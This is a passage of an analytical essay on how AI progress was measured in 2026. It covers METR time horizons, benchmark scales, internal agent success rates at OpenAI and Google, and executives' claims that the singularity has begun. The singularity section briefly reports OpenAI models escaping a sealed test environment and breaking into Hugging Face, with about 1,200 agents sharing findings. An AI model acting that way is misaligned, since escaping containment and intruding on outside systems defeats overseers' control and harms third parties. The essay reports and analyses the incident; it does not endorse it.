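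This would explain how growth can look exponential for years and then stop. As one technology levels off, another is growing fastest, so the total keeps climbing until new technologies stop arriving. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves multiplied together. But in that simplified version the percentage growth rate can only fall, so it could not have produced the speed-up of 2024. The two-part model can produce one, because the effect of reasoning is almost zero at first and grows later.

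They wanted to show that the same data supported very different forecasts, and did not claim to have refuted METR. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would postpone the plateau.

### Horizons in 2026

The single S-curve was out of date before publication. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its horizon as about 4.9 hours (interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. By May 2026, METR's chart had reached 16 hours with Claude Mythos.

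These results also count against the two-part model. Doubling every seven months from the 162 minutes of the last model in the data gives a horizon of less than six hours in July 2026. Both the plateau forecast and the old exponential were therefore too low months before they were due to diverge. METR had changed its set of tasks in January, but that explains little of the error, since METR reports that the new tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by only 11%.

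The general idea of stacked S-curves survives, because anyone can add a third curve after the fact. One candidate is renewed progress in pretraining. According to Zvi, OpenAI's pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, although the "base" part was supposed to be levelling off. But a theory that can fit any history of growth by adding curves is of little use for predicting when growth will end.

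The horizon estimates for early 2026 were also very imprecise. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Models were also solving so many of the tasks that the remaining failures gave little information about which model was better. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered this much too conservative because of Opus 4.6, though that model's horizon was so uncertain.

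METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

So far there is no sign of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast for 2026 or 2027. The Epoch Capabilities Index also doesn't clearly show a second break as large as the first. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 since late 2024. Anthropic may be an exception. Its models have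 improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on the company's own index, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

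## 2026: whether the scores can show a jump at all

The evidence for a break in 2024 depends on a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index representing the same amount of ability at 120 as at 150. In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that no existing measure of AI ability has this property. Statisticians use the term *interval scale* for a scale where equal steps always mean equal amounts. The Celsius scale is one, since warming a room from 10 to 15 degrees is the same increase as warming it from 15 to 20. Exam marks don't form an interval scale. If three pupils score 3, 4 and 6 out of 10 in mathematics, the third is probably the best, but the gap between the top two isn't necessarily twice the gap between the bottom two. Lewis thinks AI scores are like exam marks, in that they can rank models but can't show how much better one model is than another.

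### The same history on three scales

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The table shows these scores and two ways of rescaling them.

| Year | Original score | Score squared, divided by 100 | Square root of score, times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 63.2 |
| 3 | 60 | 36 | 77.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 64 | 89.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

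All three columns put the five models in the same order. The original score rises by 20 points every year. Squaring the scores makes the yearly gain grow from 12 points to 36, which looks like an acceleration. Taking square roots makes it shrink from 18.5 points to 10.6, which looks like a slowdown. If the scores only rank the models, none of the three columns is a truer history than the others.

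A jump is just as easy to create. Adding 50 to every score above 70 keeps the order, but the model of year 4 is now 70 points ahead of its predecessor. Removing a jump is even easier. Replacing each record score with the date on which a model set it also keeps the order, because later records are higher, and it turns any history of records into a straight line that rises by one year per year. Record scores therefore can't establish a jump without an assumption about how much improvement each step in the scores represents.

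The same trick works on any quantity. Someone could report the speed of the first jet-propelled cars in squared miles per hour, but nobody does, because ordinary miles per hour determine how long a journey takes. So it matters whether the units of an AI score correspond to anything outside the test.

### Points on the index and minutes of human work

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index come from the S-curve that Epoch AI uses to turn benchmark scores into ability. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a typical benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem, since the broad picture would change little. He is more troubled by the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the benchmark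 scores determine only the order of the models.

Lewis also suggests that the choice of tests produced the break in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with curves about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones. METR's collection has a similar change, from tasks that take a few seconds to longer software tasks, and progress seems to speed up roughly where models cross from one to the other. If Lewis is right, the two measures agree about 2024 because they share a flaw. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, also fits his account because it is a single benchmark with a shallower curve.

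Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. The timing also fits poorly with the part about METR. The short tasks take people at most 30 seconds, but GPT-4 already had a time horizon of four minutes in March 2023, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. That was a year or more before the estimated breaks.

Lewis argues that time horizons are rescaled test scores, although they look like a more meaningful measure because a minute is a fixed unit. On METR's tasks, each additional six percentage points of total score correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, so the same results can be described as a steady rise in the score or an exponential rise in the horizon. He suspects that this has more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

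Treating minutes as a measure of ability also implies, oddly, that the single update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, because the horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. Counted in doublings, the update was an advance of 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, and Opus 4.5.

This is a good reason not to equate minutes with ability. It does not affect the narrower claim that models can now complete tasks that take people more than twice as long as those earlier models could complete, because that claim is about human working time rather than ability. The claim does depend on how METR measured that time.

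### Who was timed, and on what

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to both the tasks and the timings. A program can score every task in METR's original collection. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and most of the environments change only when the model acts. METR itself listed these differences from real work and rated the longer tasks for "messiness". No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result, which would have made the models look much less capable. But a low success rate doesn't show how fast the models' ability is rising.

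More realistic tasks are hard to find when a program has to check the answers. METR (2025) tested agents on 18 real problems from two large open-source code libraries. The problems had taken the libraries' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR chose only problems for which the original programmer had written automatic tests, so even this selection left out work that no program could check.

Witkin also worries that models may have memorised answers. Of the 170 original tasks, 97 came from a larger set in which about a third had public solutions. METR grouped those 97 tasks into families. Witkin could identify 35 of the families, and 11 of those 35 consisted of tasks with public solutions. Memorisation could produce a false jump if a new model had seen answers that its predecessor had not.

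His most serious complaint is about the people METR timed. The 97 tasks had 286 successful timings, or about three each, mostly from engineers recruited through the professional contacts of METR's staff. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so working slowly paid more. Witkin also reports bonuses for success and speed, which counter that incentive. For example, if an engineer earns $80 an hour and a task takes people four hours on average, an extra hour of work earns $80. Finishing the task earns a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time, or $160. Finishing faster than everyone else earns another $320, which is a strong reason to hurry when there are only two or three rivals.

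Three timings per task are still very few, and the engineers may not be typical. If every timing were off by the same percentage, the doubling time would not change, but it would if the percentage grew with the length of the task. Suppose the engineers took one hour on tasks that should take one hour, but 16 hours on tasks that should take eight. Progress from the short tasks to the long ones would then look like four doublings instead of three, and the true doubling time would be a third longer than the published one.

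METR's researchers agree that their recent estimates are rough. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to eight or 20 hours.

The published interval for Opus 4.6's horizon, from five hours to 66, is too wide to show whether the model was a jump. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had come out two months earlier with a horizon of about six hours. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached eight and a half hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out. The central estimate of 12 hours is two months ahead of that trend, and the interval runs from three months behind it to a year ahead.

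Whether the scores show a jump also depends on the required success rate. Opus 4.5 had a record time horizon at 50% success, but at 80% its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

### Nine minutes at Google

In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared benchmark horizons with the work that AI companies give their own agents. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding benchmark-based estimates were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

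Those hours are estimates. Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and extends it to newer models. The longest measured 80% horizon he cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Relative to that figure, the gaps are 27 times for Google and 15 times for OpenAI, although the figure comes from an older model.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This adjustment narrows the gap, so it cannot have produced his conclusion, and if he adjusted too much, the real gap is wider.

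It is possible to check the figure roughly against OpenAI's November post. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, it reports one from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, also between March and October. METR's S-curve can be drawn through each pair of figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges on a scale of multiples. It gives these horizons:

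| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's 16 minutes without any adjustment, but the match means little because the curve has to be extended from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the result would have been 28 minutes, and at 38% it would have been seven. OpenAI's charts cover several task lengths, so Naam had more data than these four numbers.

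Naam emphasises that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and the table shows the same pattern from March. But the 50% horizon grew quickly over the same months, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. Success rose sharply on long tasks and, if the curve is right, hardly changed on very short ones. Someone who needs reliable results without checking them would care more about the slow growth at 80%, while the growth at 50% would matter more to a researcher who can spot a failure quickly and run the task again.

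Familiarity with the work explains part of the gap in level. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume one of its own researchers, a tenfold difference in speed reduces the gap to threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2, so familiarity could account for nearly all of the difference. Naam's figures are strong evidence that a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean several hours of an employee's work, but weaker evidence that the models stop improving outside the tests.

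### How OpenAI decided that an agent had succeeded

OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the sessions. In its September post, which covered January to July, OpenAI said it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Tasks with clear outcomes may also be easier for agents, which is similar to METR's problem with automatic scoring. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The November figures count tasks that agents completed on their own, and Naam notes that OpenAI had updated its method, so the figures in the two posts are not one continuous series.

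The researchers also decide which tasks to hand over. OpenAI warned that changes in their choices could explain part of the improvement, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports. The effect could be large because success varies so much with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and monitoring went from a quarter of the tasks to three quarters, the overall success rate would rise from 38.5% to 65.5% with no change in the models. That is a larger rise than OpenAI reported. The scores could also understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder problems as they come to trust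 the agents.

Tasks counted as successes in these figures can also need further work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

Google's figures depend just as much on what is counted. According to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the working code at Google DeepMind by autumn 2026, but engineers handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to AI in September, up from 7.5% in April. The report adds that Google's internal index, which combines 92 tests, rose 30% faster after the start of April than before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

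Some work has no agreed unit of success, so only experts can judge it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test in which agents got the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend on models and computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' versions. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the versions they judged. But their verdict doesn't depend on how a scale is spaced, and an improvement would be easy to recognise because reviewers would start accepting the papers.

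### Freelance projects and dollars

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

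This result conflicts with the idea that progress is confined to automatically scored tests. It is compatible with Naam's figures, because a success rate can rise quickly while most projects still fall below a professional standard.

Whether Fable 5.2 itself was a jump depends on the scale. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In percentage points, the step from 21% to Fable 5.2's 41.3% is slightly bigger than all the earlier progress from 2.5% to 21%. On the S-curve that Epoch AI uses, the step is less than half as big as that earlier progress, at about 1.0 unit against 2.3. The percentage of projects done well enough is useful to a client, but it isn't the only way to measure the advance.

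Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, because people already care about money for its own sake. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one that METR has proposed, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% had cost about $2,500 of human work. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.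 This is only one task, and METR stresses that its estimate of the cost of human work is very uncertain. But dollars and training time mean the same for people and machines, so a later model's result would be directly comparable.

### Which claims depend on the scale

Several claims from earlier years look different once the assumptions behind them are clear.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
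| GPT-4 was about nine months ahead of the trend | The spacing of points on the index |
| The index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 | The spacing of points and the mix of benchmarks |
| The time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about four | The tasks, the people timed and the required success rate |
| No other company's model outscored GPT-4 for almost a year | The ranking of models and their release dates |
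| The best agent's success on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year | The choice of projects and the judges' standards |

The claims about the index are the easiest to challenge, because another reasonable scale could shrink or remove the effect. The claim about time horizons is harder to challenge, because they are measured in units of time, which have a meaning outside the test, and their doubling time can be calculated without a separate scale for ability. It could still be wrong if the tasks or the timings distort the trend.

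Rankings and dates stay the same however the scores are rescaled, but they can change when a different test is used. Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reported that, before Gemini 4 was released, people with access to it said it did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for work. Google denied that the model was underperforming. Counting new records would be no more reliable, since a company can release one large improvement as a dozen small ones and make progress look faster.

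Comparing how long two developers take to cover the same stretch of progress avoids the scale problem. If one company takes a year to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5 and another takes six months, the second was faster on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, however far apart it places them. This can show that one developer is catching up with another, but not that the whole field has sped up. The field covers each stretch for the first time only once, so measuring a change in its speed means comparing different stretches, and the result again depends on the scale.

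The rise in scores on freelance projects depends least on a theory of ability, but it is not yet evidence of a discontinuity. Identifying a jump or a change of slope requires an earlier trend, and the Remote Labor Index began only in October 2025. OpenAI's November series has the same weakness because it starts in March. Only the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons go back far enough to show a break, and both rely mostly on tasks chosen because their answers are easy to check.

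## 2026: "We are in the singularity" and what was meant by it

The heads of several AI companies said that the singularity had begun or was close. They explained the word differently, and some of their explanations conflict with other things they said.

### Musk, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei

On 4 January 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, posted "We have entered the Singularity" on his social network X, according to the blog Pa Rock's Ramble (2026). Three days later, LaPresse (2026) reported that he had defined the singularity on a podcast as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, "a point of no return". But Umeh (2026), in *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026*, reports that later that month at Davos he predicted that AI could surpass human intelligence as early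 as 2026, so by his own definition the singularity had not happened yet. On 31 January, reacting to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). His record on dates is also poor; according to Electrek (2026), he predicted AGI by 2025 and moved the date to 2026 when that failed.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, reports that Hassabis chose the line deliberately and that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". Under that definition, the claim is true regardless of what AI is doing. In June he turned it into a prediction, which could prove false, but not before 2036. Stanford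 Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as expecting people to realise in ten years' time that they had been standing in the foothills.

Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that the takeoff had started. On 25 July 2026 he went further, saying on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some people took the break-in as support for his claim. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, disagreed because the models were pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down.

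Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* notes. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that in four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In a January interview, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), he rejected the idea that AGI would arrive at a single moment and described cognitive ability as doubling every 4 to 12 months, depending on the measure. The "end" in the title of his February interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, refers to the endgame, in which AI reaches the top of every benchmark based on human ability, as SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* explains, and not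 to a slowdown. An exponential has no special point, so the term commits Amodei to a rate of progress and not to an event.

Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, nobody making the claim had defined the singularity. That is a fair criticism of Altman, but Musk and Hassabis had each offered a definition. However, Musk's later remarks contradict his, and Hassabis's would be met whatever happened.

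### The Sydney rebuttal

Two professors at the University of Sydney, Riemer and Peter (2026), answered Altman within a week in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They use Vinge's definition of the singularity, which requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself repeatedly. They argue that current models do neither.

They also write that the term has a precise meaning. This is doubtful, since *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Even their source, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), is looser than they suggest. It allowed for routes to superhuman intelligence, such as links between brains and computers, that did not start with a machine redesigning itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses a definition closer to the Sydney one,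 in which self-improving agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and nothing in 2026 came near that.

Riemer and Peter's main argument is that a model cannot learn while it runs, because training fixes its parameters and using the model does not change them. They write that the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and had learned nothing from what it did.

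This is right about the parameters of an ordinary deployed model, but a model's behaviour also depends on what it reads. GPT-3 could already pick up a task from examples in its prompt. An agent can also save notes. If it records in a file why a method failed, it will probably try something else when it restarts and reads the file, although no parameter has changed. Agents can pass information to each other in the same way. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board, so each could use what others had discovered.

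What an agent learns can also take the form of a program. *The Anti-Singularity* discusses a proposal by Jiayi Weng to have language models rewrite code repeatedly until it performs a task well. One result is a program GPT-5.4 wrote to play the video game *Doom*. The improvement is in the code, so a later model can use it.

Notes and programs are still a poor substitute for practice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares using current AI to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks continual learning is missing. So the Sydney argument identifies a real weakness, though "cannot learn" overstates it.

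### Improvement through successors

Fixed parameters would not prevent recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good imagined machines that design better machines, and the designer need not change. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) lists three routes to self-improvement, through an AI's algorithm, its software or its hardware. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the process Good imagined when he wrote in *Import AI 458* in May (Clark, 2026) that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. The successor would get new parameters from its own training run.

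Riemer and Peter accept that models already help by generating training data, adjusting prompts and writing code for the software around them, but argue that people start each of these loops and that a new training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy. This argument is better than the one about fixed parameters. Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Full self-improvement, by the strict definition, had not arrived when Altman spoke.

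But who starts the loop matters less than how much of the work inside it people do. A person could still start every training run even if people did 90% of the work on one model, 50% on the next and 1% on the one after. By then, progress might be very fast, or chips and energy might be limiting it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes a test based on such limits, under which AI remains bounded as long as computing power, energy and data constrain it.

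A singularity needs a loop of improvement strong enough to keep speeding itself up. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) argued in late November that AI now produces new knowledge, that some of it goes into building better AI, and that "singularity" always meant this loop. One of his examples is a proof that lowered the best known bound on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices, an operation modern AI depends on. But his examples do not measure the loop's strength. Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky applies here, since tools have always helped to improve other tools, and computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades.

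### Is there a ladder to climb?

The other half of the rebuttal concerns the word "surpass". Riemer and Peter argue that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent.

If that is right, it is wrong to say either that AI has surpassed people or that it has not. The singularity as they define it could then never happen, however capable machines became. Good's definition avoids this problem because it requires a machine to be far ahead in every intellectual activity, so a machine that fails at one a child can manage does not meet it. The professors' examples are therefore a stronger argument against Altman's claim than their theory is. Marcus similarly checked ten tasks from a bet about AGI and counted at most two that AI could do.

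Musk's version in August was that AI was "already superhuman at many things". This is true, but machines have long been superhuman at some things, as pocket calculators are at arithmetic. Being superhuman at all things is a much higher threshold, and most of the public argument in 2026 was between people using that threshold and people using Musk's.

Riemer and Peter also object that models have no goals of their own, and Jackson thinks a singularity would require such goals. Neither Good nor Vinge made them a condition, and Good even hoped for a docile machine. A model that designed ever better successors because a company asked it to would fit Good's description, whether or not it had goals of its own.

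### Where the phrases come from

Neither "quiet singularity" nor "silent singularity" has an established first use. Each joins two ordinary words, so several people may have arrived at them independently. Writers have used similar wordings to mean different things. Danig suggests in *Technology Is Aware, Or Will Be* that the singularity was always a gradient rather than a moment. In a forum post, *Why the Technological Singularity May Be a "Big Nothing"*, starchild3001 (2025) argued that it might matter little, partly because people would resist adopting superintelligence. *The Singularity Is Here*, an essay by cadenceai written in the voice of an AI, calls what actually happened "quieter. And stranger" than the thunderclap people had imagined.

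It is unclear from the wording alone what someone means by "We are in the singularity," because a gradient, unlike a "big nothing," can end in enormous change. Most of the claims are that the singularity is too gradual to feel, hidden inside laboratories, already over, or a break in society's ability to keep up.

### Too gradual to feel

Jefferson Public Radio's *The Singularity Is Not Near—It's Already Here* (2026) compares humanity to a frog in slowly heating water, which implies that people don't notice the change. This conflicts with the rest of the essay, which describes people as bombarded daily with AI news and suffering from "future shock". Hassabis thinks the change is noticeable, and TelecomLive's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' remarks on AI at I/O* (2026) quotes him as saying "we can start feeling it now".

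In a more careful academic version, called gradual disempowerment, people lose control of society bit by bit, without any sudden seizure of power by machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, cites one in which human autonomy declines slowly until it reaches a tipping point. Marcus says that people can still switch AI off and fail to do so mainly out of greed. But on the gradual account, people can lose control in just that way, if nobody is willing to use a switch that still works.

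Evidence that people can still reverse course would count against the claim that we are in the singularity. If companies, hospitals or governments withdrew AI from important work and recovered within months, they would not have passed a point of no return. Several years of progress at the slower pace seen before 2024 would count against the idea that the change is gathering speed. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* treats the continued success of simple forecasts as a sign of an ordinary technology. But steady, predictable progress would not count against the idea of accelerating change, because a hyperbola is also smooth and predictable until shortly before it breaks down.

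The event-horizon version, which Bostrom describes in much the same way as Altman, is harder to test. Physicists can calculate the radius of a real black hole's horizon from its mass, so an astronaut who knew the mass and her own position could work out when she had crossed it. Nobody has proposed an equivalent of mass for AI, so nothing could refute the claim.

### Hidden inside laboratories

In the second group, the change is dramatic but most people cannot see it. *AI 2027* told this as a story in which one company keeps the best models in-house. The idea is much older. One contributor to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* expected a small segment of humanity to take off while most people took no part, and wrote that those in the singularity "will be beyond view, anyway". Axios says that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform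 daily life.

According to posts reproduced in *What is the singularity?* (Mark, 2026), Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in late November 2026 that recursive self-improvement was "occurring now, this month" and that he could not keep up with the resulting gains in intelligence.

Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of a discontinuity. They think companies can measure this best and that outsiders' guesses from indirect signals would be far less reliable. They also suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

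People with access could refute this kind of singularity fairly easily. Auditors could find that a company's unreleased models are only slightly better than the public ones, or that removing the AI would barely slow the research. OpenAI's figures are already evidence against full automation there, since in October its agents still failed more than half of the research tasks lasting two to four hours. The public can check later. Schmidt gave a month, so if he was right, models released over the following year or so should improve much faster than the old trend. The claim becomes impossible to refute if its defenders answer each disappointing release by saying that the real breakthrough is still secret.

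### Already over

The third group includes Shalizi, who placed the singularity in the industrial revolution, and Bisson, who thought people had missed it. Musk's "entered" and Altman's "in" describe a beginning, so their statements don't belong in this group.

Much of the evidence for or against a claim about the past already exists. But Shalizi's dates would still look wrong if the coming decades brought much larger changes of the kind he lists. If world output began doubling every four years, for example, the long nineteenth century would look more like a prelude. Bisson's view depends on technological progress having levelled off, so sustained faster progress across many technologies would count against it.

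Another version of the claim cannot be proved wrong. It defines a singularity as any change so large that later generations take its results for granted. Farming, writing and electricity all meet that definition, so it does not help us judge whether the 2020s were unusual.

### A break in society's ability to keep up

The fourth group is about people and institutions more than machines. The best-known attempt to date such a break is half-joking. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen calls his own method "unhinged" but draws a serious conclusion from it. He fitted the hyperbola y = a + b/(t0 − t), which becomes infinite at the date t0, to each of five measures of AI progress.

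For any trial value of t0, 1/(t0 − t) is a known number for each observation, so fitting a straight line gives the best a and b. Pedersen tried many dates for t0 and recorded how much of the variation each curve explained. The hyperbola is almost a straight line when t0 is very far away, so if the fit keeps improving as t0 moves further into the future, a line describes the data at least as well. If the fit was best at a nearer date, he took that date as a sign of a singularity.

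| Measure | How he treated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the MMLU exam questions | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | No finite date |
| Tokens of AI output per dollar | Took logarithms, then rescaled | No finite date |
| Time between major model releases | Inverted, so shorter is better | No finite date |
| Papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI | Counted over the previous 12 months | A Tuesday in 2034 |
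| Share of code written by the tool Copilot | Used only two observations | No influence |

Only the count of papers produced a date for the singularity. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people's attention to them was growing toward infinity. In February 2026 a reader found three wrong MMLU scores. Pedersen corrected them, and the date did not change.

The method would find a singularity in almost any accelerating series. Suppose a count of papers simply doubles every year, from 100 to 200 to 400. The hyperbola y = 1,200/(4 − t) − 200 passes through all three points.

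| Year | Count that doubles every year | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | no value |

This fit puts the singularity in year 4, although the true count that year is 1,600. Repeating the fit a year later with the counts for years 1 to 3 moves the date to year 5, and it will stay two years away for as long as the doubling continues. Pedersen compared his hyperbola with a line but not with an exponential. He rejected the exponential because it never reaches infinity, which assumes the result he set out to find. The 95% confidence interval around his date is also meaningful only if a hyperbola is the right curve.

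His conclusion about machines is no better supported. MMLU scores flatten as the test saturates, and the straight line for tokens per dollar means exponential growth because he took logarithms of the data. The number of papers about "emergent" behaviour grows when the word becomes fashionable or when researchers publish more AI papers of every kind. That makes it a weak measure of attention, and it doesn't measure whether governments can make decisions.

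Pedersen supports the social part of his argument with separate evidence. He notes that American employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025 and cited AI for more than 55,000 of them, or about 5%. Announced layoffs had also passed 1.1 million in five other years since 1993. The European Union's delay of its rules for high-risk AI until 2027 is better evidence, because it shows an institution missing its own timetable.

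Pedersen's date would be easy to refute if the number of papers levelled off or the best-fitting date kept moving later. Testing the broader claim requires a measure of how well institutions keep up, such as the time between the appearance of a new AI hazard and the day a rule against it takes effect. If that time stayed the same or shrank over several years of rapid progress, that would be evidence against the claim. Insights' *The Singularity Has Arrived*, which suggests that society may have crossed a "cultural singularity", points to governments rewriting laws and universities redesigning their assessments. But institutions that were keeping up would do the same. If the delay of new rules, which Pedersen cites, and their arrival, which Insights cites, are both evidence of the break, then nothing a government does could be evidence against it.

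## 2026: AI speeding up its own development

Most claims that a singularity has begun depend on AI helping to build better AI. Until 2026, outsiders had little evidence about this beyond researchers' impressions of their own productivity. That year Anthropic and OpenAI published internal figures, and Anthropic let METR study data on models it had not released.

### The step to Claude Mythos

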